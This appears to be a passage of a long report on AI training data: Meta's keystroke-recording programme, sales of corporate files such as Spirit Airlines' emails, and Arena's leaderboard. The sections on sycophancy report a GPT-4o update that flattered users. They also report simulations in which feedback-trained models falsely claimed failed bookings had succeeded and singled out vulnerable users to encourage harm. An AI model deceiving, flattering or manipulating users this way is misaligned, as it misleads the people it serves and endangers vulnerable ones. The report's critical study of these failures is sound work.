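*Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that MCI ran only on a set list of work apps and websites. But the list included Gmail. According to Platformer, Bosworth advised employees worried about this not to check personal email on their work computers. When asked how to opt out, he said nobody could on a company laptop. He said the project had passed a privacy review of "the usual kind".

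Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, promised that the company would use the data only to train models and not to assess anyone's performance. He also said that Meta had safeguards for sensitive content, but didn't say what they excluded.

Employees in Europe were exempt because of privacy and employment law. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, told Reuters that such monitoring would probably violate the GDPR. German courts allow employers to log keystrokes only in exceptional cases, such as when they suspect a serious crime. In the United States, no federal law limits the monitoring of workers, according to the Yale law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa, and state laws at most require employers to tell staff about it in general terms.

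In May, journalists reported that MCI was collecting more data than Meta had described and storing it without encryption, according to TechNadu's *Meta Pauses Model Capability Initiative (MCI) Over Data Security Concerns*. Employees worried about passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that they were training their replacements. By early June, more than 1,500 employees had signed a petition against the programme.

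Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to a memo described in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). HNGN's *Meta Scales Back Plan To Track Employee's Computer Activity* (2026) describes the exemptions as limited and meant for people with sensitive work. Pausing helps an employee who is about to enter a credit card number, but it is less useful when a colleague unexpectedly writes that she is ill, because the message may already have been recorded by the time the employee reads it.

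On June 18 an employee discovered that staff throughout Meta could open the collected data. A first attempt to fix this failed, according to Outlook Business, and on June 22 Meta suspended the programme. The exposed material reportedly included private conversations, transcriptions and performance data (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). Stone's promise had covered Meta's deliberate use of the data, but it gave employees little protection if any manager could look up what a subordinate had written. There is no public evidence that a manager did so.

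By September more than 1,800 employees had signed the petition, and Meta said taking part would be optional if it revived MCI, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta had not said whether it had trained any model on the recordings. It does not appear to have restarted or cancelled the programme since.

### Whether employees could agree to it

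At first Meta didn't ask for consent. It told employees about the recording, and they could accept it or look for another job.

Meta has a reasonable case for this. The computers belong to the company, and employees expect it to own the documents they produce on them. Ajunwa points out that employers have traditionally used this kind of software to catch people breaking the rules or wasting time. Meta promised not to do that, and training a model to use menus is a milder purpose. But the promise addresses only the fear of being punished for working slowly. It doesn't help an employee who objects to helping automate her job, or who doesn't want a record of her messages to exist.

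If Meta brings MCI back as an optional programme, employees may still find it hard to say no. In the week it announced the recording, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, or 10% of its staff, starting on May 20, and leave 6,000 open positions unfilled. It described the cuts as a push for efficiency in a year when it was spending up to $135 billion on AI infrastructure. Nothing public suggests that Meta used the recordings to choose whom to lay off, and the programme was too new for models trained on the recordings to have replaced many people.

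The layoffs affect whether employees can freely consent to MCI, even if the two are unrelated. Suppose an employee would lose $100,000 if Meta laid her off, and she suspects that refusing to be recorded would raise the chance of that from 10% to 11%. She would then expect refusing to cost her $1,000 on average, so she will agree unless avoiding the recording is worth more than that to her. This is true even if no one threatens her and her suspicion is wrong. Because employees may fear the consequences of refusing, European data protection authorities generally doubt that their consent is freely given.

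The petition is a poor measure of how many people objected. Its 1,800 signatures amount to about 2% of Meta's staff before the layoffs, but that total includes employees abroad, whom MCI didn't cover, and signing carried the same risk as refusing. Meta would get a fairer count of who agrees to be recorded if recording were opt-in and managers couldn't see who had opted in, so that people could refuse without risk.

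Meta made another compulsory programme optional in the same month. In May it had moved roughly 6,500 engineers into AI training work, a transfer employees called "the draft". Six weeks later it let each of them choose whether to continue, according to The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026). Meta can evidently offer its staff a choice when enough of them complain. But its engineers are also unusually hard to replace, and call centre staff would be less likely to get the same concession.

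Even if every employee could freely choose whether to be recorded, the people who write to them would have no say. If an American employee agrees to the recording and opens a message from a colleague in Berlin, a screenshot can capture the message, even though Meta could not install the software in Berlin. Screenshots can also capture users' personal information that appears on an employee's screen.

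### Companies that sell their files

Meta's employees are an unusual sample of office workers. Their recorded work can show a model how to run an advertising platform, but not how to schedule airline crews or check a hospital's invoices. To teach a model those tasks, labs need records from other companies. fnnews (2026), citing The Information, reports that labs have begun to buy such records through brokers and that demand has surged. The broker Protege expected the value of its transactions to grow from $30 million in 2025 to at least $100 million in 2026.

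These records are mostly emails, chat messages, code and support tickets (customers' requests for help), so they rarely include individual clicks. They are valuable mainly because they show how a task passes between people. A chat about a late delivery, for example, contains the problem, the documents that staff consulted and the decision they reached. A data vendor can remove the decision and ask a model to make it.

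Surge AI buys company records to build training environments. Nick Heiner, who leads this work, says one company's chat history, if varied and detailed, can be worth more than another's chats, emails and calendars combined. beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data* describes a similar product called Roots, a mock holding company where agents practise financial work and manage calendars.

The table shows some reported prices for company data. The prices for data from closed companies come from heise's *Lucrative internal data* and Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). The offers to companies still operating come from Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026).

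| Seller | Material | Price |
|---|---|---:|
| Closed companies, typical sale | Chats, emails, code | $10,000–100,000 |
| Keelan Miskell's crypto start-up | Code | About $25,000 |
| The same start-up | Workspace data, including chats | About $15,000, not yet paid |
| Companies still in business, offers only | Documents, emails, chats, tickets, call transcripts | $350,000–1.8 million |
| Spirit Airlines | Emails, chats, code | $10 million |

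Miskell sold his data through SimpleClosure, a company that helps start-ups shut down. It added data sales to its services in April 2026, and 47% of its deals now include code or data. Many of the available archives therefore come from companies that failed. These archives can still be useful, because a start-up can run out of customers even when its accountant does excellent work. But a lab would have to check which decisions are worth imitating.

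Nobody has published a test of whether real company records train models better than simulated ones, so buyers are partly guessing. Sellers also have reason to doubt the brokers' figures. In emails to companies, some brokers mention more than $45 billion in spending by labs on private data. That is 15 times the $3 billion annual rate of customer spending through Mercor in October, and far above any public figure for the trade in company files.

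When a company that is still operating sells its records, management gives permission and the company gets the money. Employees wrote the messages but usually have no right to stop the sale. Customers may not learn of it, although their support tickets can reveal what went wrong in their businesses. SimpleClosure says it removes everything that identifies a person, but a message such as "Our supplier can't deliver the new battery before March" names no one and could still reveal a trade secret.

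### Spirit Airlines' emails

The best-documented sale is of internal data from Spirit, an American budget airline that shut down in May 2026. Google bought the data at a bankruptcy auction in August for $10 million, beating Mercor's offer of $7.5 million, according to Hong's *‘Adding insult to injury’* (2026). The data included about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, so Google paid less than two cents per email or message. Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026) reports that the sale excluded passengers' profiles and frequent flyer records.

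Spirit offered the data for sale, and the bankruptcy court had to approve the sale. The airline's former employees had no vote. The flight attendants' union objected that the terms protected customers much better than staff, although most of the material was about staff. Google replied that it would receive no personal information, because another company would remove it first.

The union also worried that the cleaned data might keep referential integrity, meaning that each person has the same code throughout, so "Employee 4821" in one email is also "Employee 4821" in every chat. Consistent codes make the data more useful for training because they preserve who promised what to whom. But if one message mentions that Employee 4821 gave birth to twins on the day of a hurricane, a former colleague may recognise her and can then read everything else she wrote. Google had to agree not to identify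 anyone, but the August terms let it pass the data on to others, according to ITPro.

The union wanted better protection rather than to stop the sale, and it got much of what it asked for. Google agreed to leave out medical information, drug test results, disciplinary records and identity documents, and to let an independent assessor, chosen together with the union, check the cleaned data. The union withdrew its objection on November 9, and Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on November 17, according to *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026). By then, 121 members of Congress had criticised the sale.

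Unlike most workers, Spirit's employees had a union and a bankruptcy court that gave it a public hearing before the data changed hands. When a company still in business sells its chats through a broker, no judge has to approve the contract, and the staff may never find out. The settlement concerned privacy, not pay, and in August the union's president complained that flight attendants were still owed money for unused holiday and sick leave.

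### Work from earlier jobs

Labs can also get office work from the people who did it. In January 2026, according to Roytburg, OpenAI was asking contractors, through the vendor Handshake AI, to upload real presentations, spreadsheets and other files from previous jobs. They were instructed to remove confidential material first.

Here the worker gives permission and gets paid, but often has no right to sell the files. A consultant's former employer usually owns the slides she made there, and the secrets in them may belong to a client. She also has to judge what is confidential, perhaps years after leaving. If she deletes the client's name from a plan to close three factories but leaves the number of workers and the dates, anyone in the industry might guess the company. Deleting those too would make the file safer but less useful to the lab. If she misjudges what is confidential, her former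 employer could sue her, and she would have much less money than OpenAI to defend herself.

Old engineering drawings raise the same problem for companies. Suppose an engineering firm designed a pump for a chemical plant in 2009 and now sells the drawings to a data vendor. The vendor could give a model the plant's original requirements, have it design a pump and compare the result with the real one. The firm can agree to the sale if it kept the rights, but even with the engineers' names removed, the drawings might reveal pressures and flow rates that the plant's owner has hidden from competitors for years.

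In some professions, workers hold secrets that belong to people who would never have shared them with a company. Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes* describes a "data procurement worker" approaching a journalist about buying reporting notes. A freelance reporter may well own her notes and be free to sell them. But a source who told her about fraud at his workplace did so on the understanding that she would protect him, and he could lose his job if a model reproduced what he said.

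## What user votes and ratings taught chatbots

Labs pay brokers for office files and experts for rubrics, but the people who use a chatbot rate its answers for free. They also know what they wanted from an answer, which a hired rater can only guess. However, people tend to like answers that agree with them, and they can't mark down a mistake they haven't noticed. A model trained on their approval can therefore learn to flatter them or to hide its failures. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered people too much.

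### How Arena turns votes into scores

The best-known public collection of such votes belongs to Arena, a website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was first called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or a tie. Arena calls each comparison a battle. Labs often quote their Arena rankings when they launch a model.

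Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, because a simple count of wins would favour models that had faced weak opponents. Labs use the same formula for reward models, but Arena gives each language model one score for all its answers. Leaving ties aside, a lead of 100 points on Arena's scale means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points about 51%. The formula can also rank two models that have never been paired. If model A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, A will rank above C. This works only if the battles are a fair sample of what each model can do and if visitors keep asking similar things.

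### Testing many versions and publishing one

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) argues that Arena's rankings met neither condition. The paper examines about 2 million battles, most of them from data Arena published, involving 243 models from 42 developers. The researchers also ran a program that collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and recorded how the unnamed models identified themselves. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, so they have an interest in the outcome.

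Arena let labs test unreleased models under code names and publish a score only for the one they released. Singh and colleagues found 27 such models from Meta, 10 from Google, and none from an academic lab. Meta ran its tests just before it released Llama 4. According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the model Meta then made public took second place. That model was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version people could download came 32nd when Arena tested it.

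Testing many versions of a model and publishing the best score raises that score even if the versions are identical, because every score contains some luck. If scores have a standard error of 10 points, the best of ten identical models will score about 15 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested two copies of one Cohere model on Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

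Arena replied that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. It calculated that testing 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new visitors vote. It also rejected a simulation in which ten versions gained about 100 points, because the researchers had chosen how much the versions differed. That criticism is fair, since elsewhere in their paper 20 versions gain only about 50 points.

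But new votes remove only the advantage that came from luck. If the versions really differ, the lab keeps the advantage of having found the one visitors like best. Arena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help labs find their best model. In 2025 LMArena told visitors that labs learn from their votes "what tone feels more human". A lab that picks one of 27 versions this way may be choosing the most pleasant tone rather than the most reliable answers.

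### Who gets the data

Each battle also gives a developer a real request and, often, a record of which answer the visitor preferred. Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of this data from the number of battles that included its models.

| Developers | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---:|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models combined | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models combined | 8.9% |

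Anyone can download an open-weight model. Developers of fully open-source models also publish more of what went into them. On average, an open-weight model received less than 0.4% of the data.

Arena objected that open models had 40.9% of battles, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. But the two open groups in the table add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure, so the dispute is mainly about whether the split is fair. Arena shows the leading models more often because visitors prefer to use them, and the largest labs often have several.

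Labs could also increase their share of the prompts by testing more versions of a model. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it tested three versions instead of one. A lab that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt Arena sends to that model, whereas a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could ask for only 20% of the data. Arena had also almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 88% of the open-weight models and 80% of the proprietary ones.

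Retiring a model can also distort the ranking. In one simulation, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% on another. If Arena retires D before the second kind becomes common, D's early losses still count, but it misses the wins it would have had later. Real requests did change over time, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

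To test how much Arena data improves a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters on the same number of examples. Arena data made up none of the first copy's examples, 30% of the second's and 70% of the third's. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. Against a Llama model of similar size, the three copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The Arena data made the model much better at answering Arena requests in the way the judge preferred, but did not improve its general knowledge score.

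Arena points out that no human voted in this experiment, so it doesn't prove that a lab could double its win rate on the real site. Singh and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that ArenaHard rankings closely match Arena's. That makes ArenaHard a good guide to which of two models visitors prefer, but training on Arena data might improve a model's ratings from GPT-4o more than its ratings from people. Still, it is plausible that such training would raise a model's win rate on the real site, because visitors repeat prompts. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January.

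### Arena's new rules and its business

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a lab can test at once, perhaps to three. Arena did neither. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still lets labs test several versions and get the results privately. When a lab releases one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. A lab that wants a score before the release must confirm in writing that the public model will be identical, which makes another case like Llama 4 less likely. Arena also publishes a list of retired models, as the researchers had asked.

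The policy still lets Arena share conversations with labs that test unreleased models, after removing personal information. A lab with more versions to test can therefore collect more data.

In September 2025 Arena began selling evaluations based on its visitors' votes. Customers get a detailed analysis of a model's strengths and weaknesses and samples of the feedback. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that annualised revenue grew from $30 million in December to $100 million in June 2026. Customers pay according to use, so this income could fall quickly. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, says the company competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale. In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

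Unlike Mercor's contractors, Arena's voters are unpaid, but they get free use of expensive models, according to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*. Arena has more than 10 million visitors a month, and its annual revenue is less than $10 per monthly visitor. Angelopoulos told the podcast Latent Space that labs can't pay to appear on the public leaderboard or to be removed from it. But they can pay to learn more about what voters like, and richer labs can afford more of this information.

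### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI doesn't depend on Arena for votes, because it can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too much. The model also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company thinks this happened. During reinforcement learning, several weighted reward signals score each answer on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the influence of the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

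A small change in the weight given to user ratings can change which answer a chatbot learns to give. Suppose a user describes a bad business idea. An honest answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.3 from a signal that predicts thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.66. If they make up 30%, the flattering one does, by 0.69 to 0.65. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards flattery on similar requests, even though the main signal still scores the honest answer higher.

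OpenAI didn't publish its weights or train a version without the new signal for comparison, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats, which OpenAI says can make flattery worse. So the ratings were probably one of several causes, and outsiders can't tell how important they were.

It is clearer why OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The update did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small group of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users, and the new version did well. That comparison was very unlikely to reveal the flaw, because if ratings reward flattery during training, they will also reward it in the test. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI trusted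 the users' reaction and released it.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It later added tests for sycophancy to its release process, promised to hold back a model over problems with its behaviour even if users rated it well, and said it would consider letting volunteers try some models first. The commitment to hold models back matters most, because OpenAI had the testers' warning in April and overruled it.

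### What a model can learn from a thumbs-up

Some months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown in simulations how much further this could go. The researchers repeatedly trained a small Llama model, which had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

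In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. Users could not see the error and tended to rate the model badly if it mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. In a second setting, it learned to leave out the risks of harmful choices that users were considering, and in a third, to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

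The most worrying result concerned simulated users with personal problems, such as a temptation to take drugs. Most gave better ratings to sensible advice, but a few rewarded the model for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them from hints in their background, such as a sign that they were gullible. It encouraged those users while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

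Even when a large majority of users prefer sensible advice, the vulnerable minority gets little protection. Suppose each user gives +1 to an answer they like and −1 to one they dislike. Giving everyone sensible advice scores an average of 0.96, because 2% of users dislike it. Encouraging everyone scores −0.96. But encouraging only the 2% and giving everyone else sensible advice scores 1.00, so training rewards the model for telling the two groups apart. This behaviour is also hard to find. If testers check 50 randomly chosen conversations, there is a 36% chance that none involves a vulnerable user (0.98^50).

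Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the model's results on safety tests, which could give a lab false confidence. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, though the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

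The users in these experiments were simulated, so the results don't measure how often real people reward such answers. Williams and colleagues call the setting with harmful choices unrealistic. The booking result is easier to apply to real products, because users can't give a bad rating for an error they don't know about.

### Approval, satisfaction and benefit

Experiments show that people prefer flattery, at least a little. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit community whose members decide who is at fault in a quarrel. The members had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

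Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people each discuss a conflict from their own life with a chatbot. Half got a version that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other half got one that did so less often. People who talked to the flattering version rated its answers 9% higher and trusted it more. They also felt 25% more strongly that they were in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. A second experiment, which used written scenarios, produced larger effects of the same kind. Both experiments measured people's intentions straight after they read the answers, but not how many later apologised.

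Approval, satisfaction and benefit are easy to confuse, but they differ here. Approval is the rating a user gives when they read an answer, satisfaction is what they think of it later, and benefit is whether it left them better off. Suppose Omar has shouted at his friend Lena for cancelling a holiday. An honest chatbot tells him that he owes her an apology, and he rates the answer 5 out of 7. A flattering one tells him that anyone would have been angry, and he rates it 5.45, or 9% higher.

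Suppose Omar has a 50% chance of apologising after the honest answer and a 45% chance after the flattering one, a relative drop of 10%. If Lena forgives him 80% of the time when he apologises and 30% when he doesn't, the friendship has a 55% chance of surviving after the honest answer (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) and a 52.5% chance after the flattering one. Omar would hardly notice the difference, but over a million similar conversations, the higher-rated, flattering answer would end 25,000 more friendships than the honest one.

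Asking Omar again after a month might not help. If he never finds out that Lena was waiting for an apology, he may still think the chatbot was right about her. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would work much better for the false booking, because the traveller finds out at the airport. For quarrels, a lab needs the opinion of someone who isn't involved, such as the Reddit members whose votes Cheng and colleagues used. Such opinions cost a lab more than a click from Omar, though Reddit's users also gave theirs for free.

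### Flattery since 2025

Labs have made some progress in reducing sycophancy. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic answers had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% in a test designed to provoke them. Cheng and colleagues also adapted a model to endorse users' actions less often than commercial models do, so flattery in chatbots is avoidable.

Results still vary widely between models. In March 2026 Arena published BullshitBench, a test that asks more than 80 models nonsensical questions. The lowest-scoring model clearly challenged 2% of the questions, and the highest-scoring challenged 91%. Going along with a nonsensical question differs somewhat from flattery, but both avoid contradicting the user. The range suggests that a lab's training choices matter a great deal. People who switch chatbots may also get a much more agreeable one without knowing it.

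### The case for users' ratings

There is still a good argument for listening to users. If a lab relied only on its own staff and a few dozen contractors, their tastes would decide how a chatbot treats everyone. Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*, compares voting on Arena to democracy, because it is "the mechanism that allows us to represent people". Arena had collected 82 million votes by June 2026, from far more people than have contributed to any safety dataset. A confident tone can also sway paid raters, especially when they have only a few minutes for each answer.

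The comparison with democracy has limits. Arena's visitors choose to come, and many are programmers who like testing models with puzzles. Singh and colleagues mention a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Arena also cut off prompts at 12,000 characters, which excluded most work on long documents. Unlike voters in an election, who have more than a few seconds to decide and whose choice also affects other people, Arena's visitors mostly judge answers to their own questions before they have had any chance to use them.

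Users are good judges of things they can check, such as whether the code runs or whether an explanation was too technical, and they often know more about these than a hired rater. They are worse at judging a diagnosis they can't verify, and worst at judging whether they behaved badly. A contractor rating Omar's conversation may be tired or careless, but has no personal reason to take his side.

How a lab uses the ratings matters as much as who gives them. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. If its staff read a sample of those conversations and look for the cause, they learn about failures that their own tests missed, without rewarding the model for flattery. Using the ratings as a reward is dangerous because the model learns to do whatever raises them, including flattering users. But reading conversations takes staff time, while training on a reward can use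 millions of ratings automatically.

### More feedback and more reason to please

A lab with a popular chatbot has something like a private Arena. Before a release, OpenAI can collect ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns from ChatGPT users, and its competitors can't see them. A lab with few users has to buy evaluations from Arena or pay a vendor for raters.

The lab that owns the product also earns more when people come back. Suppose it has 20 million subscribers who pay $20 a month, and a more flattering model raises the share who renew each month from 95% to 95.5%. The lab keeps 100,000 subscribers who would otherwise have left, and they pay $2 million a month. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments said they were more likely to return to the flattering chatbot. A data vendor, by contrast, earns the same whether or not Omar renews his subscription.

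Bad publicity discourages flattery. When people mocked an obviously flattering update to GPT-4o, OpenAI restored the old version within days. But a model that became slightly more agreeable with every release would cause no such scandal, and its ratings would look like steady progress.

Users can also resist a correction. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained about losing the older model's warmth that the company brought it back for paying subscribers within days. Some had good reasons to prefer GPT-4o, and warmth is not the same as flattery. But a lab that tries to make its chatbot more honest should expect some customers to object and to give its responses a thumbs-down.
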